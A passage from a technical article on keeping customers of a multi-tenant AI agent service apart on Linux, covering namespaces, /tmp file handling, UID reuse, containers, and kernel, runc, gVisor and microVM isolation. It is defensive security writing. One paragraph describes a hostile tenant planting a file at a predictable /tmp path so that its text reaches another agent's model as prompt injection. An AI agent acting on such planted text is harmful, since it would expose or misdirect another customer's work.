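A separate network namespace solves that. The `--net` option in the command above gives the model's command its own loopback interface, which the launcher has to bring up before it drops root. Two customers can then both use port 8000 without conflicting or reaching each other's services. Commands inside the namespace can no longer reach the proxy's port on the host, but they can still reach a Unix socket with a path, which is another reason to give each customer their own socket. The laboratory's firewall works better for jobs that run on many machines at once and have to communicate between them.

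A proxy that must keep its port can still identify users by the laboratory's method, because the kernel stores a UID with every network socket. Prout and colleagues also had to find the process because they needed its groups, but a proxy that only has to identify the calling tenant can use the UID alone.

Abstract Unix sockets have no file, and therefore no permission bits, so any process in the same network namespace can try to connect. The program that owns the socket can ask the kernel for the caller's UID, but not every program does. Prout and colleagues list abstract sockets among the few paths between users that remain open on their systems. The others are file names in shared directories such as `/tmp` and some direct traffic over InfiniBand, a fast network used in supercomputers. Giving each customer a separate network namespace also blocks connections between customers through abstract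 sockets, even on kernels too old for Landlock to do so.

### Shared memory

Two programs can exchange data quickly through a region of memory that both have open. Linux represents some of these regions as files in `/dev/shm` and tracks others, called System V segments, in a separate list. Both kinds have an owner and permission bits, so a separate UID protects the contents unless the program that created the region opened it to everyone, as some do. Other tenants can see that a region exists even when they can't read it. Running a command with `unshare --ipc` gives it its own list of System V segments, but `/dev/shm` is a directory, so hiding it requires a private mount.

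### Competing for processor, memory and disk

Separate accounts on one host still share its memory, disk and processors. If customer 1041's command uses up the memory, the kernel starts killing processes to free some, and may kill one of customer 1014's. A command that fills the disk stops every tenant from saving files. Tenants can also tell from the speed of their own commands that another tenant is busy, although speed alone doesn't reveal what that tenant is doing.

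At the laboratory, one job that requested too much memory could bring down all the others on the same machine, because schedulers let several users' jobs share a machine by default. Reserving a machine for a single job prevents that but wastes capacity when a user runs many small jobs. The laboratory therefore gives each machine to one user at a time, and that user's other jobs can use the remaining capacity. Users can log in by SSH only to machines where they have a job running.

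Prout and colleagues kept `hidepid=2` anyway, because people still share the machines used for logging in, transferring data and debugging. But the machines that run most of the jobs have only one user at a time, so the laboratory's experience with them provides little evidence of how well accounts alone would keep users apart.

A separate machine for each customer makes sense for long, heavy jobs but would be wasteful for an agent that runs a few short commands per request. A microVM for each customer comes close to that separation and uses fewer resources. On a shared machine, the service can put all of a customer's processes in one control group and limit the group's memory, processor time and number of processes. Disk quotas can limit each UID separately, which would be impossible if all customers shared one account.

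Memory and processor limits have to apply to each tenant. Open WebUI's sample configuration limits its container to 2 GB of memory and two processors. This protects the rest of the host, but in multi-user mode one user could still use up the container's whole allowance.

### GPUs

A graphics processor (GPU) doesn't track which user owns the data in its memory, so the laboratory assigns each GPU to one user at a time. Programs reach a GPU through a special file in `/dev`, and the laboratory sets that file's permissions so that only the assigned user's private group can open it.

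GPU memory also keeps its contents after a job ends, so the next user could read them. After each job, the scheduler runs a script that clears the GPU using the manufacturer's procedure.

An agent service that offers GPUs can copy both measures. It should kill all of the previous tenant's processes before it clears a GPU and hands it to the next tenant, because a surviving process may still have the device file open.

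## Temporary directories

An owner-only workspace protects only the files inside it. On Linux, every account can also create files in `/tmp`, `/var/tmp` and `/dev/shm`, and many programs put intermediate results there by default. `/tmp` is usually held in memory, so a reboot empties it, while `/var/tmp` is on disk, according to *Using /tmp/ and /var/tmp/ Safely*, a guide from the developers of systemd, the service manager most Linux distributions use. `/dev/shm` is meant for shared memory, but programs can write ordinary files there too.

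`/tmp` belongs to root and has mode 1777, so every account can list it and create files in it. The leading 1 is the sticky bit, which lets an unprivileged account delete or rename an entry only if it owns the entry or the directory. Without this bit, any account that can write to the directory could delete or rename everything in it. The sticky bit doesn't affect who can read a file.

### One intermediate result

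Suppose customer 1014's agent saves part of an API reply before summarising it:

```
jq '.orders' reply.json > /tmp/result.json
```

When Bash creates a file, it requests mode 0666. The kernel then removes the permissions in the process's umask, a setting that each process inherits from its parent. The usual umask, 022, removes write permission for the group and for everyone else, which leaves 0644. Commands run from any other account on the machine, including customer 1041's, can therefore find the file by listing `/tmp` and read customer 1014's orders.

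How long the file stays readable depends on where it is, unless something deletes it sooner:

| Location | What eventually removes the file |
|---|---|
| `/tmp` | a reboot if it is in memory, or systemd's cleaner after 10 days in which nobody reads or changes the file |
| `/var/tmp` | the same cleaner, after 30 days |
| `/dev/shm` | a reboot |
| any of them, in a container with no cleaner | usually the deletion of the container |

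Sankar's supervisor deletes the workspace at the end of each request, but the clean-up he describes doesn't cover files that a command left elsewhere in `/tmp`. Those files could remain until the platform replaces the container.

Another customer can receive the data without anyone looking for it, because models tend to choose obvious file names. Suppose customer 1041's agent later runs a similar script:

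```
jq '.orders' reply.json > /tmp/result.json
python3 summarise.py /tmp/result.json
```

The first line fails with "Permission denied" because the existing file belongs to UID 10002. By default, Bash still runs the second line, so the Python program summarises customer 1014's orders for customer 1041. The model receives an error message followed by a plausible summary, and may pass the summary on.

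Vercel's instructions for running several agents in one sandbox include an example that writes to `/tmp/output.txt`. Vercel promises isolation only for home directories. Vercel's agents all work for one customer, so a collision in `/tmp` would mix up only that customer's data.

### Planted files and links

A hostile tenant can also interfere with another tenant's work by creating a file with a predictable name. If it creates `/tmp/result.json` first, the other tenant's script may read the hostile tenant's file. When an agent runs the script, the file's text can end up in the model's input, allowing prompt injection.

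An attacker using another account can put a symbolic link at a predictable name in `/tmp`. If a root process then writes to that name, it may follow the link and overwrite a file that the attacker couldn't have changed. Checking that the name is free before writing doesn't solve this, because the attacker can create the link between the check and the write. Programs should use functions such as `mkstemp`, which choose an unpredictable name and create the file in one step that fails if the name exists. In shell scripts, `mktemp` does the same.

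Linux has four settings that block common forms of these attacks, which Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/* describes:

| Setting | What it prevents when it is on |
|---|---|
| `protected_symlinks` | following a symbolic link in a sticky directory that everyone can write to, unless the link belongs to the process's user or to the directory's owner |
| `protected_hardlinks` | creating a hard link, a second name for an existing file, unless the user owns the file or may both read and write it |
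| `protected_regular` | writing to another user's existing file in such a directory when the program meant to create a new one |
| `protected_fifos` | the same mistake with a named pipe, which would pass the data straight to whoever is reading from the pipe |

A value of 0 turns a setting off and 1 turns it on. For `protected_regular` and `protected_fifos`, 2 extends the rule to group-writable sticky directories. Both rules exempt files owned by the directory's owner, which is root for `/tmp`.

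The hard-link rule applies in every directory, because hard links can be dangerous outside `/tmp` too. Ubuntu's *File handling* gives the example of a user making a hard link in their home directory to `/etc/shadow`, which stores password hashes. The user still can't read the file, but a privileged program that refuses to follow symbolic links might open it through the hard link.

These settings don't stop anyone from reading an ordinary file, so they wouldn't have prevented the mix-up with `/tmp/result.json`. The symbolic-link rule also applies only to links directly inside a sticky, world-writable directory. If an attacker creates the subdirectory `/tmp/reports` with mode 0755 and puts a link inside it, the rule doesn't apply.

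All containers on a machine share these settings with the host. A service should therefore check the values on the host itself:

```
sysctl fs.protected_symlinks fs.protected_hardlinks \
  fs.protected_regular fs.protected_fifos
```

### Temporary-file flaws in AI coding tools

Several AI coding tools have recently had flaws of this kind. From version 2.1.59 until the fix in 2.1.128, Claude Code's `/copy` command wrote the model's response to `/tmp/claude/response.md`. OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) explains that the file had mode 0644 in a directory with mode 0755, so any local user could read the response and any secrets in it. An attacker could also create `/tmp/claude` in advance and put a symbolic link in it, a case that `protected_symlinks` doesn't cover. The advisory rates the flaw 4.4 out of 10, partly because a more privileged user on the same machine had to run `/copy`.

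The coding agent Pi had a flaw that let one local user run code as another. When somebody started Pi with a temporary extension, it looked for the extension at a predictable path under the shared temporary directory and loaded anything already there instead of downloading a fresh copy. Corgea's *Pi Agent* points out that an attacker only had to put code at the right path before the other user ran Pi, without needing to win a race. The kernel's four settings wouldn't have helped, since Pi was reading existing files. Two CrowdStrike researchers reported the flaw on 29 May 2026, and six days later the developers released a fix that moved the extensions to a directory with mode 0700 in each user's home directory.

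GCVE's *OpenClaw session transcript files were created without forced user-only permissions* reports that OpenClaw saved session transcripts in its own storage without forcing owner-only permissions. On machines with a loose default umask, other users could read the transcripts, including any secrets in tool output. The same umask exposes files created in `/tmp` in the same way. OSV's *GHSA-33hm-cq8r-wc49* (2026) reports a related flaw in OpenClaw's check on which local files the agent could attach to a message. The check accepted any path under the host's temporary directory, even outside the sandbox, so an attacker who could supply such a path could have OpenClaw read and send other programs' temporary files.

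Developer tools have the same problem, and a coding agent may run them many times a day. Through version 9.0.2, the Python test runner pytest uses directories named `/tmp/pytest-of-<username>`, and any tenant can find the usernames in `/etc/passwd`. According to CIRCL's *CWE-379*, other local users can exploit this naming pattern to block the tests or possibly gain privileges.

These advisories show that a service can't count on the tools it installs to handle `/tmp` safely, even if its own code does. None of them describes an actual attack.

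### How agent sandboxes treat /tmp

Coding agents on a programmer's own computer usually leave a temporary directory writable, because many tools fail without one. Codex's default write-capable profile lets commands write to the project and the system's temporary directories, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Administrators can control `/tmp` and the directory named in the `TMPDIR` variable separately. In the older configuration format, the options `exclude_slash_tmp` and `exclude_tmpdir_env_var` make them unwritable.

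According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the working directory and a per-user temporary directory. A per-user directory separates the temporary files of different accounts better than a shared `/tmp` does. Anthropic also says that the files Claude Code itself writes while running go to `/tmp` on Linux unless the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR`. A service that runs Claude Code under tenant accounts should set that variable for each account.

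Whether a sandbox has a private `/tmp` can also depend on what the machine supports. The sandbox described in *Admin Hardening Options* normally uses a mount namespace, but on Ubuntu 24.04 it falls back to Landlock unless an administrator intervenes. Landlock can allow or deny access to the shared `/tmp` but can't provide a private one.

These defaults suit a single-user computer, where most of the other accounts belong to system services. On a machine shared by many customers, commands that can write to the real `/tmp` can leave files there that other customers can read.

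### Workspaces under /tmp

Sankar puts the workspaces themselves under `/tmp`, at `/tmp/sandbox/tenants/<hash>/<request>/`. The permissions on the last directory protect its contents, but each directory above it matters too, since whoever owns a parent directory can rename what is inside it:

| Directory | Suitable owner and mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp` | root, 1777 | the normal setting |
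| `/tmp/sandbox` | root, 0711 | tenants can't rename or replace `tenants` |
| `/tmp/sandbox/tenants` | root, 0711 | tenants can't rename or list each other's directories |
| `<hash>` | the tenant, 0700 | other tenants can't see the request identifiers in the names below |
| `<request>` | the tenant, 0700 | other tenants can't open the files |

Sankar's diagram and test checklist show mode 0700 for each tenant's directory, but he doesn't say who owns the two directories above it. Presumably the root supervisor creates them, which is safe if it does this when the container starts, before any tenant's command has run.

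If `/tmp/sandbox` is later missing, a tenant could create it before the supervisor does and own it, because anyone may create a directory in `/tmp`. Operations that create a whole path at once, such as `mkdir -p`, succeed even when part of the path already exists. The supervisor could then put every customer's workspace inside a directory that one tenant controls. That tenant still couldn't read a workspace with mode 0700, but it could replace the `tenants` directory with its own directory tree and receive other customers' later uploads.

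A cleaning job could create this opening by deleting `/tmp/sandbox` after a period of inactivity. It could also delete files that an agent still needs. Workspaces that last for one request are unlikely to reach systemd's 10-day limit, but according to systemd's documentation, files unpacked from an archive can keep their old dates and so be eligible for deletion immediately. A program can prevent this by holding a lock on the directory, because the cleaner skips locked directories and everything below them. Administrators can also exempt a path in the cleaner's configuration.

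Keeping workspaces out of `/tmp` is simpler. Under a root-owned directory such as `/srv/work`, no tenant can create the parent directory before the service does, and systemd doesn't clean up old files there by default. The service therefore has to delete old workspaces itself.

### Keeping temporary files private

Moving the workspaces doesn't stop commands from writing to `/tmp`. A service can deal with that in several ways:

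| Remedy | Protects files at a fixed path in `/tmp`? | Hides their names? | Covers `/dev/shm`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TMPDIR` in the workspace | no | no | no |
| umask 077 | yes, unless the program changes the mode | no | yes, with the same exception |
| systemd's PrivateTmp | yes | yes | no |
| `pam_namespace` | yes | yes | if the administrator lists it |
| private mounts made by the launcher | yes | yes | if the launcher mounts it |
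| Lincoln Laboratory's kernel patch | yes | no | yes |

Setting `TMPDIR` is the easiest option. The supervisor creates a directory such as `/srv/work/1041/files/tmp` and puts its path in the command's environment. Both systemd and AWS recommend that programs use this variable, and many do, as does Python's standard library. But some programs always write to `/tmp`, and the variable has no effect when the model includes a path such as `/tmp/result.json` in a command. Sankar's published list of environment variables doesn't include `TMPDIR`.

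With a umask of 077, new files get mode 0600 and new directories 0700. The supervisor's child process can set it before starting `setpriv`, and every program in the command inherits it. In the earlier example, customer 1041's Python program would then fail with "Permission denied" instead of summarising customer 1014's orders. The umask doesn't affect existing files, so a hostile customer could create `/tmp/result.json` with mode 0666 and wait for another customer to write data into it. A service that relies on the umask therefore also needs `protected_regular`, which prevents this.

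MIT Lincoln Laboratory went further and patched the kernel. Prout and colleagues describe the patch, which adds a security mask, or smask, that works like a umask of 007 that users can't turn off. An unprivileged user can't give permissions to everyone, even with `chmod`. The patch also limits access control lists, so that users can share files only with groups they belong to. Support staff can use a tool called `smask_relax` to open a shell where they can publish datasets or software for all users.

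On an agent service, the same patch would also stop a model from opening its whole workspace to other users with `chmod -R 777 .`. The patch requires each user to have a private group, and other users can still see the names of files in `/tmp`. The main drawback is having to maintain a modified kernel, which a service that rents space on a container platform can't do.

The other remedies use mount namespaces to give each tenant its own `/tmp` directory. systemd does this for a service when the service's `PrivateTmp` option is on. The Fedora Project considered turning on this option for most of its services in Fedora 17, after roughly weekly reports of new flaws in programs that used `/tmp` insecurely. It noted that giving each user a separate `/tmp` can easily break programs that use the directory to communicate with the user.

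PrivateTmp is easy to misapply here because it works for a whole service. If an administrator turns it on for the supervisor, all the commands the supervisor starts share one private `/tmp`, and tenants can still read each other's files there. To give each command its own `/tmp`, the supervisor would have to start each one as a separate service, which `systemd-run` can do. This works because the option defines a new namespace for the process, as Linux Audit's *PrivateTmp setting* explains. However, systemd deletes the private directory when the service stops, so a file that an agent saves in `/tmp` with one command is gone by the next. According to systemd's documentation, the option also isn't available in some containers.

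`pam_namespace` gives each user a separate copy of chosen directories for a login session, according to *pam_namespace(8)*. The copy can persist between sessions, so an agent's later commands can find its earlier files. An example by Desai and Mraz in *namespace.conf(5)* does this with `/tmp` and `/var/tmp` for every account except root and adm. The administrator has to enable the module for each program that opens sessions. It can work with `runuser` but not with `setpriv`, which doesn't open a session.

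For a service that already uses its own launcher, private mounts are probably the best choice. The `unshare` command shown earlier creates a mount namespace anyway, because `--mount-proc` needs one. Inside it, and before dropping root, the launcher can run:

```
mount --bind /srv/work/1041/tmp /tmp
mount --bind /srv/work/1041/vartmp /var/tmp
mount -t tmpfs -o mode=0700,uid=10001,gid=10001,size=64m \
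  tmpfs /dev/shm
```

The supervisor first creates `tmp` and `vartmp` beside the tenant's `files` directory, with the tenant as owner and mode 0700. Programs that always use `/tmp` then write to the tenant's directory, so two customers can both use `/tmp/result.json` without conflict. Files in `/tmp` and `/var/tmp` remain available to the agent's later commands until the supervisor deletes them at the end of the request, but files in `/dev/shm` disappear when the command's namespace ends.

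The launcher needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN to create these mounts, and many container platforms don't grant it. In Sankar's layout, the new `/tmp` would also hide the workspaces, so he would have to move them first. Where mounts aren't possible, a service can combine `TMPDIR`, a umask of 077 and the kernel's four settings. Other tenants could still see file names in `/tmp` and plant readable files there, and a program that sets its own permissions could still expose its data.

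## Containers and the shared kernel

Docker and similar software build containers from the same parts: private mounts, a private process list and a private network interface. The processes in a container have their own namespaces and file tree, but they use the host's kernel. A service can run one container that holds an account for every tenant, as Sankar and Open Terminal do, or it can give each tenant a separate container. People often call both designs "running the agent in a container", but the two designs protect tenants very differently.

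### Many accounts in one container, or a container for each tenant

Tenants with accounts in the same container share its process list, `/tmp`, loopback address and account list. The container separates the whole group from the host, but only UIDs and file permissions separate the tenants from each other. A tenant with its own container has its own copy of all four, and other tenants' workspaces have no path in that container unless somebody mounts them there.

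| What goes wrong | Accounts in one container | A container for each tenant |
|---|---|---|
| A workspace has mode 0755 | other tenants in the container may read it | other tenants have no path to it |
| A command gains root inside its container | it can read every workspace there | it finds only its own tenant's files |
| A command takes over the host's kernel | it can read everything on the host | it can read everything on the host |

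The shared container also needs more privileges than a container that runs one agent. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a sample Docker command for a hardened single-agent container. The command removes all capabilities, sets no_new_privs, makes the container's own file system read-only and runs everything as UID 1000. A supervisor inside that container couldn't switch to tenant accounts because it would lack CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID, so a service that keeps many tenants in one container has to restore both capabilities.

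### Root in a container

A process that runs as UID 0 in a container normally has UID 0 on the host too. The Kubernetes project (2026), whose software many companies use to run containers across groups of machines, warns that such a process is root on the host if it escapes through a kernel flaw or a badly configured mount.

Until then, the container's root is weaker than the host's. It can access only the container's file tree, and Docker starts the container with a reduced set of capabilities. According to Docker, a container rarely needs to mount file systems or load code into the kernel, because the host does both.

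The reduced capability set doesn't protect tenants who share the container. By default it still includes CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, CAP_SETUID and CAP_SETGID, so root in the container can open any workspace there or take on any tenant's UID. Root in the container also has the same UID as root on the host, 0, so it can read root's files in any host directory that an administrator mounts in the container. Mounting `/etc`, for example, lets it read the host's password hashes.

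### Remapping the numbers

A user namespace avoids this by renumbering the container's users. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* uses this line as an example:

```
testuser:231072:65536
```

It reserves 65,536 host UIDs, starting at 231072. The kernel adds 231072 to each UID in the container to get the UID on the host:

| UID in the container | UID on the host |
|---|---|
| 0 | 231072 |
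| 1000 | 232072 |
| 10001 | 241073 |
| 65535 | 296607 |

The container's root still has root's powers inside the container. If a root process escapes, it runs on the host as UID 231072, which has no account there and owns none of the host's own files. Its capabilities also apply only inside the namespace. According to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, this includes CAP_SYS_ADMIN, while CAP_SYS_MODULE, which normally lets a process load kernel code, has no effect at all.

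Docker leaves remapping off by default. When an administrator turns it on, Docker uses the same range for every container, so UID 10001 in any container is UID 241073 on the host. This mapping protects the host from the containers but does less to protect the containers from each other.

Kubernetes gives a separate range of host user IDs to each pod, a group of one or more containers that it starts together. If one pod's range starts at 65536 and the next pod's at 131072, UID 10001 becomes 75537 in the first and 141073 in the second. A process that escapes from one pod can't match the owner or group of another pod's files on the host (Kubernetes, 2025), so it gets only the access that those files allow to every user.

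Remapping doesn't add separation between accounts within one container. UIDs 10001 and 10002 are still different afterwards, and the container's root can still open both workspaces. But with remapping, the launcher runs inside a user namespace, where the platform can grant it the CAP_SYS_ADMIN it needs for private mounts with much less risk.

*User namespaces graduated stable in Kubernetes 1.36* notes that user namespaces limit the damage after a container escape but let processes reach more of the kernel's code. It recommends combining them with seccomp, Linux's filter for system calls. A service can let the platform create one user namespace for the container and use seccomp to stop tenants' commands from creating more.

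### User namespaces in Kubernetes

Kubernetes developers opened the first proposal to support user namespaces about ten years ago. The feature became available by default in version 1.33, in April 2025, and stable in version 1.36, in April 2026. Each pod must still set `hostUsers: false` to use it. Without that setting, root in a container is still root on the host, even after an upgrade.

In practice the feature needs Linux 6.3 or later, because Kubernetes keeps several of its own files on a memory-based file system that earlier kernels can't remap. It also needs recent container software, such as containerd 2.0 with runc 1.2. A pod with its own user namespace can't use the host's network or process list. It also can't mount NFS volumes, a common kind of network storage, so a service that keeps its workspaces on NFS can't use the feature yet.

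A similar-sounding option runs Kubernetes' own programs on each machine without root (Kubernetes, 2026). It has been available since 2021, when it was in alpha, and moved to beta in version 1.37. It doesn't put pods into user namespaces, but an administrator can use it together with the feature that does.

### Two customers with UID 10001

A file records its owner only as a UID, and each container in Sankar's system assigns UIDs separately, in the order tenants arrive. This does no harm there because his workspaces are temporary and, as far as he describes them, local to the container. Suppose instead that a service runs two such containers and mounts one shared volume at `/srv/work` in both, so that agents can continue their work in either.

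| Order of arrival | Container A | Container B |
|---|---|---|
| first | customer 1041 gets UID 10001 | customer 1014 gets UID 10001 |
| second | customer 1014 gets UID 10002 | customer 1041 gets UID 10002 |

Customer 1041's agent works in container A and saves its files in `/srv/work/1041`, which belongs to UID 10001 and has mode 0700. Customer 1014's next request goes to container B, where the model gets a path wrong and issues `cat /srv/work/1041/invoices.csv`. The process runs as UID 10001, which owns the directory, so the kernel allows the read and the command prints customer 1041's invoices.

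A check of the permissions would find nothing wrong. Running `ls -l` in container B would mislead an administrator, because it looks up user ID 10001 in that container's account list and shows customer 1014's account as the owner. The root-owned parent directory doesn't protect the files either if the private groups have the same numbers as the accounts.

The problem will probably first appear when customer 1041's next request goes to container B, where it runs as UID 10002 and can't open the customer's workspace. An administrator might fix that by changing the workspace's owner to UID 10002. Customer 1041 can then work in container B, but in container A, UID 10002 is customer 1014, who now owns the workspace.

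User namespaces don't solve this. Kubernetes mounts volumes in a way that reverses the remapping, so a process with UID 10001 in any pod creates files that belong to 10001 on the disk. Kubernetes does this deliberately so that pods can share volumes and administrators can turn user namespaces on or off without changing the owner of every file. Docker's remapping would store the owner as 241073 instead, but files from both containers would still have the same owner.

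Private mounts do help, because they leave the other workspaces without a path, whoever owns them.

### UIDs that come back

Within one container, if the service deletes the newest account, the next customer can get the same UID, because `useradd` by default chooses the number just above the highest one in use. Deleting the first customer's files beforehand may not be enough. If an administrator later restores them from a backup, they still have the old UID, so the new customer owns them.

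The remedy is to assign each customer a UID once, outside the containers, and never reuse it. The service's database can take each UID from a counter that only goes up, and should keep the record after the customer leaves. Each container then creates the account with `useradd --uid` and the stored number. Before running a command, the supervisor can check that the workspace has the expected owner and stop if it doesn't. Correcting the owner automatically would hide the mistake and might give the files to the wrong customer.

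Calculating the UID from a hash of the customer's name needs no database, but it can give two customers the same UID. Sankar's range has only about 50,000 numbers, so with 300 customers the chance that at least two share a UID is about 59 per cent.

If the service never reuses a UID, it can have at most 50,000 customers over its lifetime. Linux allows about four billion UIDs, but a container in a user namespace gets only 65,536 by default, and switching to a higher one fails. Since Kubernetes 1.33, administrators can give pods larger ranges.

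### The Docker socket and broad capabilities

Anyone with access to the Docker socket, which some Open Terminal installations provide, can bypass file permissions. Docker's main program normally runs as root and doesn't check whether the caller's UID could open the directories it attaches to a container. Docker therefore advises administrators to let only trusted users control the program.

Remapping doesn't close this route, because a caller can ask for a new container with remapping switched off. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help either, because it protects the socket's entry in the file system but still lets requests through.

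The program that starts a container for each customer often has access to the Docker socket too. Docker warns that a web server that starts containers must check the parameters it receives carefully, so that a malicious user can't make it create arbitrary containers. A safer program would accept only a customer number and choose the image, mounts and options itself.

Broad capabilities have a similar effect. In a container without a user namespace, CAP_SYS_MODULE lets a process load code into the host's kernel, and the `--privileged` option gives a container every capability. Under *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel doesn't guarantee protection against harm done with privileges that an administrator granted, so its developers don't count such harm as a kernel flaw.

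Some services need one extra capability while they start up. Open WebUI's filter for outgoing traffic requires CAP_NET_ADMIN to set its firewall rules. Open Terminal permanently drops the capability once the rules are in place, and exits if it can't drop it. This is a sensible model for Sankar's design, because a tenant's command with CAP_NET_ADMIN could delete the rules that confine it to the proxy.

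### "A much safer bet"

Sankar calls relying on the kernel instead of his own code "a much safer bet".

According to the kernel developers' threat model, an unprivileged user can protect stored files, memory and communications from other unprivileged users, and a bug that breaks this protection is a security breach. The developers promise this only for maintained versions of the kernel, so a service that doesn't install updates can't rely on it. They also assume that the processor works as specified. Where the hardware leaks data, the kernel's countermeasures are "best-effort".

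Separate accounts on a shared kernel protect better against a model's mistakes than against a hostile tenant. When a model mistypes a path, only the kernel's permission check has to work, and that check is a small, old piece of code that every Linux machine runs constantly. A hostile tenant can also attack everything else that an ordinary process may ask of the kernel, including network protocols, encryption and memory management. A serious flaw in any of those can give the tenant root access, which bypasses the permission check.

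### Flaws in the kernel and in runc

The past 13 months have produced a long list of such flaws. These are some of the most relevant:

| Flaw | Became public | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| three flaws in runc | 5 November 2025 | a container with specially chosen mounts can escape | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431 | 29 April 2026 | an ordinary user can become root or escape a container | in the kernel's source code on 1 April |
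| CVE-2026-41579 in runc | 22 June 2026 | a malicious image can delete or create certain files on the host | runc 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0 |
| Bad Epoll, CVE-2026-46242 | early July 2026 | an ordinary user can become root | available by July |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | 20–21 October 2026 | an ordinary user can become root | none merged when the exploit became public |

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, let an ordinary user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the user could only read. It affected most Linux distributions released since 2017, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, and a working exploit appeared within 24 hours of the announcement. In *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), the University of Toronto told administrators to fix shared hosts and Kubernetes machines first.

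UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine flaws for the period from 18 May to 7 July 2026. All nine had public exploit code and an available patch. The university marked two, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as actively exploited. gHale's *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (2026) reports that a team at Seoul National University showed that Bad Epoll was exploitable in practice and received $92,337 from Google.

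Administrators at first had no patch to install for ZDI-CAN-33367, a flaw in code that an earlier fix had missed. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that a support company used the public exploit to get root on current versions of Debian, Ubuntu and AlmaLinux. Nobody had reported attacks by 24 October. Stopping unprivileged users from creating user namespaces was expected to block the public exploit, but the support company hadn't confirmed this, and containers that run without root need those namespaces.

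Separate accounts give no protection against flaws of this kind, because attackers can exploit all of them from an ordinary account, which every tenant already has. Removing parts of the kernel that agents don't use does help. Copy Fail was in an optional interface to the kernel's encryption code, and several others on the university's list were in network protocols that few agents need. A service can block those modules before anyone finds the next flaw in them. It can't block epoll, where the Bad Epoll flaw was, because programs such as Node.js use it to wait for input.

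The flaws in runc matter more to services that start a container for each tenant. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes use runc by default to start containers. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that attackers can exploit the three flaws of November 2025 by starting containers with custom mounts, including mounts in a Dockerfile, the recipe for an image. A tenant who can supply a Dockerfile can therefore choose mounts, while one who can only type commands in a running container can't. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) rates the severity of one flaw at 7.3 out of 10. According to AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory*, the three flaws affected runc versions up to 1.2.7, 1.3.2 and 1.4.0-rc.2.

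The runc flaw of June 2026 also needs a malicious image, but it is much milder. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), an attacker can only delete files called `ptmx` or create a fixed set of links. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* says the flaw can't be exploited under Docker. A service that builds every image itself is at much less risk from either flaw.

### How AI has changed the rate of discovery

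Researchers now find kernel flaws much faster, mostly because AI models help them. Theori, the company whose researcher found Copy Fail, used AI-assisted analysis. Willison (2026) quotes the kernel developer Willy Tarreau, who says that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day by early 2026. He describes the previous year's increase as "AI slop" but says most of the new reports were correct.

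Official counts of Linux kernel vulnerabilities have also risen. Schaumann (2026) counted 432 new kernel CVEs in just over 31 hours on 19 and 20 July. TechSpot (2026) reports that each kernel release used to fix about 500 CVEs and now fixes nearly 2,000.

Most of these flaws are minor and in old or obscure drivers, according to the Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Many have also been there for years, and every fix removes one for good. The figures therefore don't mean that the kernel has become four times as dangerous.

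In the meantime, services have less time to react. Tarreau says there are now daily cases of different people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. If two researchers can find a flaw independently with similar tools, an attacker can find it too, before there is a fix. A published fix can also reveal the flaw. The fix for Copy Fail was public for 28 days before the announcement, and somebody who had a model read each change to the kernel might have noticed it. Nobody running an agent service can assess 432 flaws in a day and a half, so it makes more sense to replace hosts with freshly patched ones on a short, fixed schedule.

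### gVisor

gVisor handles most of a container's system calls itself, so it acts as a second, much smaller kernel between the container and the host. An exploit for a flaw in Linux's encryption code, for example, would reach gVisor's code instead. To get to the host, an attacker would first have to find a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

The slowdown depends on what the commands do. According to Anthropic's documentation, pure calculation is about as fast as before, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower. A coding agent does this last kind of work when it searches a large repository. Sankar expected little slowdown because his agent mostly waits for API replies, but he hadn't yet measured it.

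He would turn gVisor on for the whole pod with one setting. This would protect the host and make most Linux exploits useless, but all his tenants would then share gVisor's kernel in place of Linux's. They would still share a container with a supervisor that runs as root. A flaw in gVisor's kernel or the supervisor could expose every tenant in the pod. To separate the tenants, the service would need a gVisor container for each one. He would also have to retest his firewall rules, because gVisor normally uses its own network code.

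### MicroVMs

A tenant's command that exploits a flaw in its microVM's kernel gains control of only that microVM. To reach another customer's microVM, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in the code that imitates their hardware devices. Firecracker, a hypervisor built for microVMs, leaves out most of those devices. According to Anthropic, it can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory to each. The guest's kernel and programs need additional memory.

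Like gVisor, microVMs separate customers only if each customer has a separate one. Fifty customer accounts in one microVM share its kernel, just as they would share a host's kernel.

Hypervisors have flaws as well. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) describes one that had been in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, since 2010. The flaw let a virtual machine crash its host or escape into it. The developers fixed it in Linux versions 6.1.177, 6.6.144, 6.12.95, 6.18.38 and 7.1.3 on 4 July 2026, two days before it became public. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* explains that the flaw is in nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run others inside itself, and that the host's kernel needs the fix. An agent's microVM rarely needs nested virtualisation, so a service can turn it off. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*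 reported no known attacks at the time and describes an attacker who already has root privileges. An unprivileged account inside the microVM would therefore have added another obstacle.

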